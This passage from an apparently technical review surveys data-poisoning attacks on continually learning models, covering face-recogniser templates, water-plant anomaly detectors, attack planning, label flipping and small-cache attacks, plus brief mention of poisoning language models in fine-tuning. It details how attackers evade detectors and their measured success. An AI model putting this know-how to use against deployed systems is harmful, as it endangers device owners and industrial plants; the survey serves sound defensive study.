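The victim would notice very little, because the recogniser kept all the genuine photos and so rejected the owner hardly more often than before. This also defeats Kloft and Laskov's stopping rule, which relies on a rise in false alarms, and a phone has no separate set of verified photos to measure that rise. An earlier attack by other researchers was much easier to notice. The recogniser it targeted started with five photos and discarded old ones, and after five false samples it was rejecting its owner more than 40% of the time.

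Attackers who did not know the network did much worse. When they designed the glasses for one network and used them against another, between 5% and 30% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. Most failures happened at the start, because the system accepted no version of the disguise. Even these attackers could practise on the target system to judge how strong the disguise had to be.

Lovisotto and colleagues added all the glasses digitally to existing photos, where they covered about 9% of the image. A real attacker would have to make a new pair for each step and wear it in front of a camera, where lighting and pose also affect the result. Other researchers have fooled face recognisers with printed glasses, but poisoning requires more precision than a single impersonation, because the system rejects a photo too far from the template, and one too close to it barely moves the average.

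Current products update their templates. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* explains that Face ID updates its stored data after successful unlocks, and also when a close match fails and the user then enters the passcode. Apple says Optic ID, the iris recogniser in its Vision Pro headset, updates its template after every successful authentication. Windows Hello was stricter when Lovisotto and colleagues described it in 2019, asking for a PIN or password before any update.

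Their results do not transfer directly to an iPhone. The simulated recogniser kept every accepted photo permanently, while Apple says Face ID uses a newly added face representation for a finite number of further matches and then discards it. An attacker would therefore have to keep adding false samples to maintain their effect. Face ID also relies on infrared depth sensing, which coloured glasses designed for ordinary photos may have little effect on.

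### Checking the direction of updates

To detect the attack, Lovisotto and colleagues compared the directions of consecutive updates. False samples all have to pull the template towards the attacker's face, while genuine ones should scatter in different directions. For each new sample, the recogniser computes the arrow d between that sample and the average of the template. It then compares the arrow with the previous one:

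similarity = (d₁·d₂) / (|d₁| × |d₂|)

The similarity is 1 if both arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If it is too high, the recogniser removes the suspicious samples.

Genuine updates can also all differ from the template in the same respect, for example when someone grows a beard or starts wearing sunglasses. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore tested the method on more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the method misses attacks as often as it flags genuine updates.

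| Genuine change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

With the threshold set this way, the method detected more than 99% of attacks at the second false sample. By then, the recogniser accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photos.

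A false positive rate of 7.7% is still high for a phone. If a phone updated its template 20 times a day, the method would flag one or two genuine updates daily, and almost every flag would be a mistake because attacks are rare. Each mistake does little damage, since the phone loses an update but the owner can still unlock it. The real rate might also be lower, because the test sequences consisted of photos that shared a feature.

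The bigger weakness is that the method compares only consecutive updates. In the tests, the false samples came one after another, but an attacker who added one a day, while the owner kept unlocking the phone in between, would leave no two next to each other. The method also needs two samples, but one false sample can be enough to fool a recogniser that compares faces with the nearest stored photo.

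### Compromised sensors in a water plant

An attacker who takes over a sensor can make it report any value at any time, which seems to give much more freedom than a loudspeaker or a pair of glasses. But in *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to hide ten attacks from an industrial attack detector this way, and the detector resisted all ten.

Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days during which researchers staged 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten in which the attacker falsifies a sensor reading. In one, the reported water level in a tank rises by 1 mm a second, so the plant pumps water out of a tank that isn't filling, which can empty the tank and damage the pump.

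The detector was an autoencoder that checked short runs of readings from related sensors. The operator regularly retrained it on new data that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and tried to shift it in small steps until the planned attack would raise no alarm. This could work only if each step passed the current detector and the retrained detector raised no false alarms during normal operation.

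This method could not hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. When Kravchik and Shabtai weakened the attacks, four went undetected at strengths between 0.35 and 0.55, where 1 is the width of a sensor's normal range. Three of those failed once the detector also used two more related sensors. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold, and it failed when they halved the threshold.

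A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) got quite a different result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, where they tried to hide seven attacks on water-level sensors from a similar detector. Their simpler method moves the false readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack, and takes smaller steps whenever the detector raises an alarm. It hid all seven attacks when the detector processed readings in runs of two, and six when the runs were 10, 20 or 30 readings long.

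The attacker still had full knowledge of the detector, so the attacker's knowledge does not explain the difference. The later study left out the three attacks on pressure and flow sensors. It also replaced the recorded attacks with simulated ones, because the original recordings lacked the true values of the falsified sensors. The simulations applied the same changes to recordings of normal operation. The detector's design and training had also changed. The two studies do not show which of these differences mattered most, so the complete resistance found in 2020 is best read as a result about one setup.

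*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), extended the tests to two other water systems, one simulated and one a physical test plant. At least one of their two methods succeeded at every run length they tried on both systems.

These detectors normally run in a plant's control network, not on the sensors. One detector with four input signals has 68,160 weights, which take up about 273 kB at four bytes each. That would fit easily on a gateway but not in the 264 kB memory of the basic microcontroller board described earlier.

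### Why physics limits the poison

To go unnoticed, a false reading has to agree with the plant's other readings. Suppose a tank has a floor area of one square metre, and two litres flow in and one litre flows out every second. Its level must rise by 1 mm a second. An attacker who controls only the level sensor and reports a steady level will contradict the flow meters.

A detector that receives only the level readings might learn to accept this. One that also receives the flow meter readings would have to learn that extra inflow no longer raises the level, which conflicts with all the genuine recordings in its training data. It might then raise false alarms during normal operation. This would explain why adding two sensors stopped three of the attacks in 2020.

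The protection depends on the attacker not having compromised the other sensors too. Kravchik and colleagues point out that spare sensors are designed to protect against breakdowns, and that an attacker could compromise several at once because they often share a location and a supplier.

False readings also have to be consistent over time, because the detector checks overlapping runs of readings and each false value must be plausible in every run that includes it. In the 2021 study, the attacker usually had to inject more poisoned recordings when the runs were longer. One attack that falsely reported a high water level needed one poisoned recording when each run had two readings, but 15 when each run had 30.

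Pushing a sensor's reading beyond its usual range is harder than falsifying a value within it. On artificial wave-shaped signals, Kravchik and colleagues hid changes of up to 0.9 at the lowest point of the wave, where the false value stayed inside the normal range, but at most 0.5 at the highest point. Part of this difference was deliberate, because the detector's last layer could not produce values far outside the normal range and allowed at most 0.5.

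A working plant reacts to false readings, which is another obstacle for the attacker that recorded data leave out. In the threat model of all three studies, the attacker's false value goes to both the plant's controller and the detector. The controller opens or closes valves in response, and the sensors the attacker hasn't tampered with then measure the effects.

The 2022 study illustrates this with a simulated chemical plant that has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable controls. In one attack, the attacker makes a sensor overstate how much liquid is flowing out of a vessel called the separator. The controller partly closes the outlet valve, then gradually reopens it as the liquid level in the separator rises. When the attacker stops falsifying the reading, the controller receives the true, much lower value and opens the valve further. Liquid rushes into the next vessel and forces the plant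 to shut down.

Controllers in the simulation compensated for small and medium false changes, while large ones set off safety alarms immediately, so the attacker has a narrow range to work in. The poison also approaches the real attack step by step, and its last steps may be strong enough to shut the plant down before the detector has learned to accept them. Kravchik and colleagues therefore looked for the weakest change that would still cause a shutdown.

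An attack's success also depends on how much time the attacker has. On the artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost any change, except values that the detector's last layer could not produce. But many attacks required several times as much poisoned data as the original training set. During a long attack, normal changes in the plant could undo the poison, and an operator might notice something wrong.

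### What the attacker has to know

Kravchik and colleagues justify assuming a fully informed attacker by noting that state-sponsored groups often carry out attacks on industrial plants. They also used artificial signals to test what happens when the attacker is wrong about the detector.

Most attacks failed when the detector used a different training algorithm. Of 32 attacks that worked on a detector trained with ordinary gradient descent, 13 also worked when it was trained with a variant called Momentum, and nine when it was trained with another called Adam. Poison designed for a detector that takes in short runs of readings usually worked on one that takes in longer runs, but poison designed for longer runs usually failed on shorter ones.

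Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 test configurations to hide the planned attack from a convolutional network, a different type that scans a signal with small filters. The poison reduced that network's error on the attack by about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to bring it below the alarm threshold. A somewhat higher threshold might therefore have let some of these attacks through.

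An operator can make the attack harder without changing the type of network, either by lowering the alarm threshold or by having the detector look at longer runs of readings. Kravchik and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 on the SWaT data caused no false alarms. Using longer runs reduced the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches, and its maximum is 1.

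In another test, two detectors ran side by side, one using 2 readings and the other 22. Hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 poisoned recordings against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against both together. The test used artificial signals and only the simpler attack method. Running a second detector would also take up memory that a small device may not have.

### Writing directly into the training records

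An attacker who can edit stored training data avoids most of these obstacles, because the false records do not have to pass an alarm check and no controller reacts to them. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 types of detector, again with the SWaT data. They trained each detector once, so they did not test repeated updates, but their results show how much the effect depends on the choice of model.

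The researchers added records from the staged attacks to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original set. The table gives F1 scores for some of the detectors before and after randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the original set were added.

| Detector | How it judges a new reading | Clean data | 1% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.305 |
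| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.335 |
| LOF | How densely training records surround it | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.440 |

The scores of four other detectors barely changed. PCA, the type of detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked, scored 0.813 on clean data and lost at most 0.045 in the tests, even with 10% added. The other three lost at most 0.068.

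If five records of an attack get into a KNN detector's training data, a later reading from the same attack may have five close neighbours, and the detector will treat it as normal. The thousands of genuine records further away make no difference. PCA summarises all the records together, so a few false ones have little influence on the result.

The test may exaggerate the damage to detectors such as KNN. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random into training and test sets, so the two sets could contain records of the same attack taken a second apart. This overlap is realistic if the attacker plants records of the exact attack they plan to carry out later, but less realistic if attack records get into the archive by accident.

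Ozbek and colleagues found that altering normal records was much less effective than adding attack records. Small random errors in up to 10% of the normal records hardly affected any detector. But random errors tend to cancel out, and they did not test errors that all pushed a sensor's readings in the same direction.

An alarm check before training would have removed many of the added records. When trained on clean data, the 11 detectors caught between 58% and 86% of attack readings. The attackers in the studies by Kravchik and colleagues had to get every poisoned sample past such a check, but someone with write access can insert records after the check.

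## How does an attacker choose poison without seeing future data?

An attacker who alters a data stream has to commit to each false sample before the next genuine one arrives. The sample's effect depends on what the model learns afterwards, which the attacker can only guess. In experiments, not knowing the future data has weakened attacks surprisingly little, as long as the attacker could track the model's weights and the data did not drift.

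### Poisoning as a control problem

Control theory is about steering a system through a series of actions whose effects last. Zhang and colleagues describe poisoning in these terms. The state consists of the model's current weights θ and the genuine sample z that has just arrived. The attacker's action is the sample a that they pass on in place of z. The learner then applies its update rule f, for example one step of gradient descent:

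new θ = f(θ, a)

Every step has a cost for the attacker:

cost = λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much a differs from z)

The second term penalizes visible changes, and λ sets how much the goal matters to the attacker relative to that penalty. The goal can be a particular set of weights, any model far from the correct one, or a backdoor.

The attacker tries to minimise the total cost over time, weighting a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. If they knew the distribution of the genuine data, they could in principle work out the best action for every state. They don't, so they have to estimate the distribution from the samples they have seen.

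### Early or late?

A longer example with the pressure model shows when an attacker should attack. Suppose the model's weight has reached the correct value of 1.1, its cache holds one sample, and ten readings of (2, 2.2) follow. The attacker can change one reference value from 2.2 to 1.0. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, this change lowers the weight by 0.24, and each honest sample afterwards removes 40% of the remaining error. If the learning rate instead falls over time, as 0.1 divided by the update number, later samples have less influence.

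| Learning rate | Position of the false sample | Error in the final weight | Errors after all ten updates, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | First | 0.002 | 0.60 |
| Constant | Last | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Falling | First | 0.106 | 1.47 |
| Falling | Last | 0.024 | 0.024 |

If the model's learning rate is constant, an attacker who cares only about the final model does better by waiting until the end to poison the data, while one who cares about every prediction along the way does better by starting immediately. If the learning rate falls over time, poisoning early is better in both cases.

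In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri found much the same pattern in linear classifiers. In their semi-online setting, the learner trains on a stream and only the final model is used. In their fully online setting, the model is in use while it learns, as on most devices that keep learning, and the attacker wants to do damage throughout.

The attacker knew the entire stream of 400 samples in advance and could change a limited number of them within a fixed range. Even with that knowledge, there are about 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 samples out of 400, too many to check, so the attacker tried three shortcuts. The first repeatedly changed whichever sample had the most influence on the result. The second looked for the best run of consecutive samples to change. The third made some of the changes at the start, to teach the model something false, and spread the rest evenly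 to reinforce it.

In the semi-online setting, the first two methods mostly changed samples near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and near the start if it fell fast. In the fully online setting, they mostly changed samples near the start, although the first method spread its changes out on some datasets. Teaching and reinforcing worked best overall in the fully online setting.

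The attacks did more damage in the semi-online setting and when the learning rate fell quickly. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that the final model then depends too heavily on a few samples. They suggest averaging the weights from the second half of training, but did not test this. A device that has to follow drift cannot let its learning rate fall towards zero, so the results for a constant rate are more relevant here.

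### Planning against an imagined future

Zhang and colleagues removed the assumption that the attacker knows the data stream in advance. Their attacker collects the genuine samples seen so far and draws from them at random to simulate future data. The attacker then works out the best series of false samples for that simulated future, uses only the first one, and plans again when the next genuine sample arrives. Engineers also use this method, called model predictive control, to run cars and chemical plants.

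In a toy test, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. All the attackers faced the same 500 samples, and the planner looked 100 steps ahead. A lower score means a better attack.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy, considers only the current step | 3,372 |
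| Planner | 1,265 |
| Policy learned in advance by trial and error | 1,267 |
| All-knowing, sees the whole stream | 1,256 |

The planner achieved 99.6% of the improvement possible with full knowledge, while the greedy attacker achieved 11%. The greedy attacker altered each sample only slightly, because a larger change never brought an immediate benefit. The planner made large changes at the start to move the estimates quickly, then needed only small ones to keep them there.

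Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten tasks with real data, each with 300 samples. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on all seven tasks where it planned 80 steps ahead. The other three tasks had more inputs, so computing time limited it to 20 steps, and it did worse. On all ten tasks, the greedy attacker did barely better than no attack.

Planning was slow, with a limit of 24 hours on a desktop processor for 300 false samples, or nearly five minutes each. The learned policy also took 24 hours to train, but the attacker could train it beforehand on 1,000 earlier samples and then use it without further training. The policy did nearly as well as the all-knowing attacker on most tasks.

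### What ignorance of the data can cost

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by planning with an estimated distribution instead of the true one:

extra cost ≤ γ · C_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

C_max is the highest possible cost of one step. ε is the error of the estimate, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 2. If the data can take only finitely many values, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples the attacker has seen, so quadrupling the samples halves the bound.

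The bound is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, it comes to 9,900 × C_max × ε. An attack's total cost can't exceed 100 × C_max, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.01. For data with just 100 possible values, the theorem guarantees an estimate this accurate with 95% confidence only after about 1.4 million samples. The attackers in the experiments managed with 1,000 or fewer, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that not knowing future data does little to stop an attacker.

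### When one step ahead is enough

A greedy attacker can improve its poor results by giving the next step enough weight. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studied an attacker who changes only the labels, and found that this can bring a greedy attack close to an all-knowing one.

Let d be how far the learner has moved from the correct model (d = 0) to the attacker's target (d = 1), and let a be how far the attacker moves each label in the same direction. For a linear learner with D inputs, learning rate η and large batches, one update is

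new d = d + (η/D) · (a − d)

If the attacker keeps a constant, d gradually approaches a. The cost of each step is proportional to C·a² + (1 − d)², where C is the price of changing labels. Once d equals a, this cost is lowest at

d = 1/(C + 1)

A greedy attacker considers only the price of the current change and the learner's position after the next update. Suppose they multiply the second of these by a weight W. For small learning rates, the learner then ends up at

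d = 1/(1 + C·D/(W·η))

In the simulations, D/η was 50. With C = 1, the learner moves only 2% of the way to the target if the weight W is 1, and 50% of the way if W is 50, which is the best the attacker can do for that value of C. A single update moves the learner only a fiftieth of the way to the new labels, but the change lasts for about 50 updates, which the larger weight accounts for. The greedy attacker in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues had no such weight.

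An attacker can find the right weight without the formula by simulating the learner on past data before the attack starts. Margiotta and colleagues calibrated their greedy attacker this way. In tests on a linear learner with batches of one, it chose nearly the same changes as an attacker who knew the whole stream, and did only slightly worse. For a small neural network, they could not compute the attack with full knowledge of the stream, so they compared the greedy attacker only with other practical methods, all of which did worse.

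### The critical attack strength

If the attacker wants a classifier to give the opposite of every correct answer, the learner's output in the linear model above is (1 − 2d) times the correct output. At d = 0.49, the output is 2% of its correct size, but its sign is still right, so accuracy is 100%. At d = 0.51, the sign flips and every answer is wrong. Since d = 1/(C + 1), accuracy falls from 100% to 0% when C drops below 1.

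Monitoring accuracy alone would give no warning, but the outputs would shrink visibly long before the collapse. At the threshold, every label moves halfway to its opposite, which on average affects this learner the same way as flipping half of all labels at random. If an attacker controls a random share of each large batch and cannot report labels beyond the target's, d cannot exceed that share, so they need at least half the samples to cause the collapse.

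Small batches help the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues showed that if the attacker applies the same change to every label in a batch of P samples, and the inputs follow a normal distribution, the learner's average position becomes

d = 1/(C·P/(P + 2) + 1)

With C = 1, d is 0.75 for batches of one, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. In a small batch, the attacker can make larger changes to the samples that move the weights most. An attacker who sets each label separately gets 0.75 at any batch size. Small batches also make the weights fluctuate more, so average accuracy declines gradually instead of dropping suddenly at one point.

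Accuracy also fell steeply with real images, in classifiers that told handwritten 1s from 7s and cats from dogs. The cat and dog classifiers were large pre-trained networks in which only the last layer kept learning, as on many edge devices. In these tests, the attacker could change every label and the learner had no defences.

### Harmless-looking batches that prepare a damaging one

A gradual attack gives the owner time to notice falling accuracy and stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack that keeps accuracy nearly normal for a long time and then causes a large drop in one update.

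When a model with learning rate β trains on a batch, its loss (a measure of its error) on other data changes by approximately

−β × (gradient on the other data · gradient on the batch)

Normally both gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker wants a model for which the product is strongly negative on one batch, the trigger batch. Training on that batch then makes the model worse at everything else.

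The attacker slightly alters the images in a long series of batches that come before the trigger batch. The gradient of each altered batch has to resemble that of the unaltered batch, which keeps accuracy up, while also pushing the weights towards a state in which training on the trigger batch harms the model. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, the trigger batch does its damage during training, and the model then fails on ordinary inputs.

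Pang and colleagues tested the attack on a network that sorted small photos into ten classes. They stopped the preparation early if accuracy fell below about 80%. The table gives accuracy before and after one update on the trigger batch of 100 photos.

| Trigger batch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, without preparation | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Poisoned, without preparation | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Clean, after preparation | 80.9% | 76.9% |
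| Poisoned and refined during preparation | 81.2% | 70.1% |

In the two poisoned cases, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 10% of its brightness range. The third row is perhaps the most troubling, because the batch that did the damage contained only genuine photos, so no inspection of it could have found a problem.

The paper's headline result, a much larger drop from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step, comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the model updates directly. An attacker who can only falsify data should expect a drop closer to the 11 points in the table. In a similar test where the attacker controlled only 10% of each batch during the preparation, the drop was about 6 points.

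Percentages can be misleading here as well. Pang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 fully poisoned batches make up only 4.8% of all the samples the network ever trained on, but the attacker controls every sample in those batches. They measured the damage right after a single update, so their results don't show how quickly clean data would repair it. Rolling back to a version saved during the preparation would restore good accuracy, but that version might still be vulnerable to the same trigger.

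### Newer results

In most recent work on attacks, the attacker still plans only one step ahead. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers an attacker who intercepts each batch and can flip a limited number of labels. The best labels to flip depend on all later training, so the attacker flips those that turn the current gradient furthest from its proper direction, or those that bring the weights closer to a chosen target.

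An attacker with few chances to interfere also has to decide when to use them. *Learning to Attack* (2026) studies attacks on learners that repeatedly choose between options and learn from the outcomes. Its attacker scores each opportunity by how likely the attack is to succeed, how much damage it would do and how suspicious it would look. As the attack budget runs low, the attacker gives more weight to avoiding suspicion.

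According to *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), changing the order of training data helps an attacker less than adding specially made samples. Reordering genuine data alone had a modest effect, and the networks kept learning. Adding 200 of the special samples could leave accuracy 10% lower after five passes over the data, even though the learner shuffled everything.

Training on clean data afterwards can also weaken an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this while fine-tuning language models, which are much larger than any model on a sensor board. Poison worked best when the attacker spread it evenly through training, and training on 100,000 clean samples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

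*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the control problem to find an upper limit on what any attacker can gain. It assumes an attacker who sees everything the learner does but supplies each sample only with a fixed probability p. If the weights stay within limits, the average change per step in any function of the weights must be zero in the long run. The attacker's average gain therefore cannot exceed the largest value that the gain plus the function's expected change can take in a single step.

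For a running mean, this takes only a few lines. Let the true mean be 0, let a fraction p of the samples be false, and let each false sample a lie within a distance r of the true mean. The learner's current estimate m moves by η(z − m) after each sample z. The function m/η then has an expected change of p·a − m per step. Adding the attacker's gain, m, leaves p·a, which is at most p·r. An attacker who controls 5% of the samples can therefore shift the estimate by at most 0.05r on average, however they adapt. This matches the limit for a fixed dataset behind a fixed filter, because the region of permitted samples never moves in either case.

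Bose and colleagues computed such limits for linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% poisoned samples, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded them. The limits depended strongly on the learner's settings, and poorly chosen settings left the learner vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The team has not extended the method to deep networks.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves guarantees for learners that may decline to answer. Adaptive attackers make such proofs harder because a common technique is to imagine the clean samples arriving in a different order, which would change the poison an attacker sends in response to them. The proof avoids this problem by comparing the learner with one that has stored only clean samples.

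### What an attacker on a real device could know

An attacker may be able to track the weights of someone else's device without reading them. If they have bought the same product and extracted its starting model and update rule, they can run a copy and feed it the same samples. This works best when the attacker has compromised a terminal that supplies all the device's data. An attacker who controls one sensor out of ten sees only a tenth of the samples, so their copy will gradually diverge from the real model. Random choices inside the device, such as which stored sample to overwrite, also make the copy diverge.

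The attacks place quite different demands on the attacker.

| Attack | Data needed | Knowledge of the model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | The whole stream, in order | Everything | Repeated search over the stream |
| Planner | Past samples | Current weights and update rule | Up to five minutes per sample |
| Learned policy | 1,000 earlier samples in the tests | Current weights, and a copy to practise on | 24 hours beforehand, little afterwards |
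| Calibrated greedy | Past samples | Current weights and update rule | Very little for a linear model |
| Accumulative | Each batch as it arrives, and a trigger batch chosen in advance | Current weights and gradients | 100 rounds of adjustment per batch |

The planner is too slow for the motor monitor built by Hu and colleagues, which collects a training batch in about a third of a second, but it would be fast enough for a device that trains on a few samples an hour. For a linear model, the calibrated greedy attack needs only two short sums of products per sample, so even a small chip inside a compromised sensor could probably keep up with the motor monitor.

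Precise control over the false samples is harder to get. The accumulative attack adjusts thousands of pixels by exact amounts. Someone who controls the cable between camera and processor can do this, but someone holding objects in front of the lens cannot. Changing labels requires much less precision, but the attacker needs access to whatever supplies them, and many edge devices train without labels.

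In their main experiments, Wang and Chaudhuri, Zhang and colleagues, and Margiotta and colleagues all drew genuine samples from a distribution that did not drift during the attack. On a device whose data do drift, the attacker's estimate of future data goes out of date. This should hurt a policy trained once in advance more than a greedy attack, which can keep recalibrating on recent samples, but none of these studies measured the difference.

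## How does a small cache change the attack?

A small cache reduces the computation an attack needs, because the attacker can work on a few hundred samples at a time instead of a whole dataset. In the experiments that deal most directly with such caches, all from one research group, it did not make the attack clearly more damaging. Zhu, Wen and colleagues began with a white-box attacker in *Poisoning Attack against Online Regression Learning with Maximum Loss for Edge Intelligence* (2022). In *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* (2023), they gave the attacker less knowledge and split the data stream into caches.

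In the 2023 study, the cache holds L samples, and new samples overwrite β of them at each step. With L = 100 and β = 20, every sample stays for five steps, and the device trains on it five times. With β = L, the device replaces the whole cache after training on it once.

The attack targeted a model that forecasts a power plant's hourly energy output from four inputs: air temperature, air pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. The model is a linear regression, so it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Zhu and colleagues had 9,568 records from one plant and rescaled every value to lie between 0 and 1. They ran the tests on a board with 256 MB of memory, about a thousand times that of the basic microcontroller board described earlier.

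### Watch, select, alter, insert

The attacker has grey-box access. They know the type of model, the training method and the samples currently in the cache, but not the weights, which they estimate by training a copy of the model. The attack has four stages.

In the first stage, the attacker watches the stream until they have a full cache of samples.

They then run the copy on each sample and select the ones it predicts worst, up to the permitted poisoning rate. These samples have the most influence because each update multiplies a sample's error by its inputs, so a larger error moves the weights further. Zhu and colleagues give a different reason, that samples with a high loss usually lie on the decision boundary. This reason applies only to classifiers, because a model that forecasts a continuous quantity has no decision boundary.

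The third stage alters the inputs of the selected samples but not the recorded energy output. The pressure model shows why the direction of the change matters. Suppose its weight is already correct at 1.1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the cache holds four correct samples, one of them (2, 2.2). If the attacker changes that raw reading from 2 to 3, the next update lowers the weight to 1.0175, whereas changing it from 2 to 1 raises the weight to only 1.1275. The first change moves the weight three times as far from its correct value, even though both changes are the same size.

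With four inputs, the attacker computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each one, and moves them all a little in the direction that raises it:

new x = x + α × (slope of the error as x changes)

The step size α was 0.01. If a value leaves the range from 0 to 1, the attacker sets it to the nearest limit. They then retrain the copy with the altered samples and test it on clean samples from the next cache. The attacker has to wait for those clean samples to arrive, so the poison lags behind the stream unless they have similar data from elsewhere.

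Finally, the attacker inserts the altered samples into the stream. The study's formulas add them to the genuine samples instead of replacing any, so a poisoning rate of 20% would mean that one training sample in six is altered.

### Ten small problems instead of one large one

Poisoning takes a lot of computation because each change to a false sample changes the model that training produces. The attacker has to retrain a copy of the model before judging the next change, so training becomes an inner optimisation problem within the attacker's own. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, point out that the inner problem disappears if the device takes one gradient step at a time, because the attacker can calculate that step directly. In Zhu and colleagues' formulation, the device fits each cache fully, so the inner problem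 remains but covers only one cache.

Attacking a small cache takes less time because the work grows faster than the number of samples. When the attacker alters samples one by one, each alteration requires retraining on the whole cache. A cache ten times as large has ten times as many samples to alter, and each retraining covers ten times as much data, so the work could grow a hundredfold. The measured growth was slower, with 8.5 times as many samples (9,568 instead of 1,125) taking 18 times as long at a poisoning rate of 20%.

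Zhu and colleagues divided the 9,568 records into ten caches and attacked them in turn. The ten attacks took 17.4 seconds in total, compared with 34.7 seconds for one attack on all the records. They describe this as less than half the time, but it is slightly more than half. The forecaster's mean squared error, the average of its squared errors on test data, was 0.0448 in both cases.

The damage did not build up from one cache to the next. The error was 0.044 after the first, 0.039 after the fourth and 0.049 after the tenth, with no clear upward trend. Kloft and Laskov showed that an attacker who supplies every sample can push a fixed-window detector a little further each time, but here every cache also contained many genuine samples. If the device fits each new cache fully, the result depends mainly on the share of poison in that cache and very little on earlier rounds.

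The time saved makes no practical difference when attacking this forecaster. Its records are hourly averages, so a cache of 957 takes 40 days to fill, and the attacker needs only about two seconds to process it. An attacker who impersonates a sensor over the network could also run the computation on a laptop. Speed matters more for an attacker confined to a compromised device with a fast stream, such as the motor monitor that collects a training batch in about a third of a second. The one-by-one attack took 0.39 seconds on 285 samples at a 20% poisoning rate, but that was for a linear model with four inputs, and the motor monitor trains a neural network.

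### How much damage the attack does

Zhu and colleagues also tried altering samples in groups to save more time. The attacker finds the run of consecutive samples with the highest average loss, alters the whole run, and retrains only once. This is faster, but the attack is weaker because the run usually includes samples that the model predicts well.

The table shows the forecaster's error on 1,125 samples. Without poison, it was 0.0035. The older attack works on a fixed dataset and picks its samples at random.

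| Poisoning rate | Error, older attack | Error, one by one | Error, in groups | Time, one by one | Time, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.78 s | 0.18 s |
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 1.19 s | 0.28 s |
| 15% | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 1.54 s | 0.42 s |
| 20% | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.024 | 1.91 s | 0.61 s |

At 20%, the forecaster's typical error (the square root of the squared error) rose from about 6% of the plant's output range to 22%. That is a large loss of accuracy for a model with so few weights to corrupt.

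Selecting samples with a high loss helped less than the table suggests. Compared with the older attack, it raised the error by up to 26% on 1,125 samples and by 0% to 16% on 9,568 samples. It didn't help on 285 samples, where the two attacks tied at rates of 5% and 20% and the older one did slightly better in between. Zhu and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

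The researchers did not simulate a power grid, but they also argue that the poisoned forecasts would endanger one, because forecasts normally have to stay within 5% of the true value. If that limit applies to the same rescaled values, the clean model's typical error of 6% already exceeds it.

### Caches with too few samples

Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack at a 20% poisoning rate on sets of different sizes. These are some of the results:

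| Samples | Error with poison | Error without poison | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.554 | 0.0176 | 31 times |
| 76 | 0.053 | 0.0039 | 14 times |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.0046 | 10 times |
| 189 | 0.045 | 0.0028 | 16 times |
| 285 | 0.039 | 0.0035 | 11 times |
| 1,125 | 0.037 | 0.0037 | 10 times |
| 9,568 | 0.042 | 0.0036 | 12 times |

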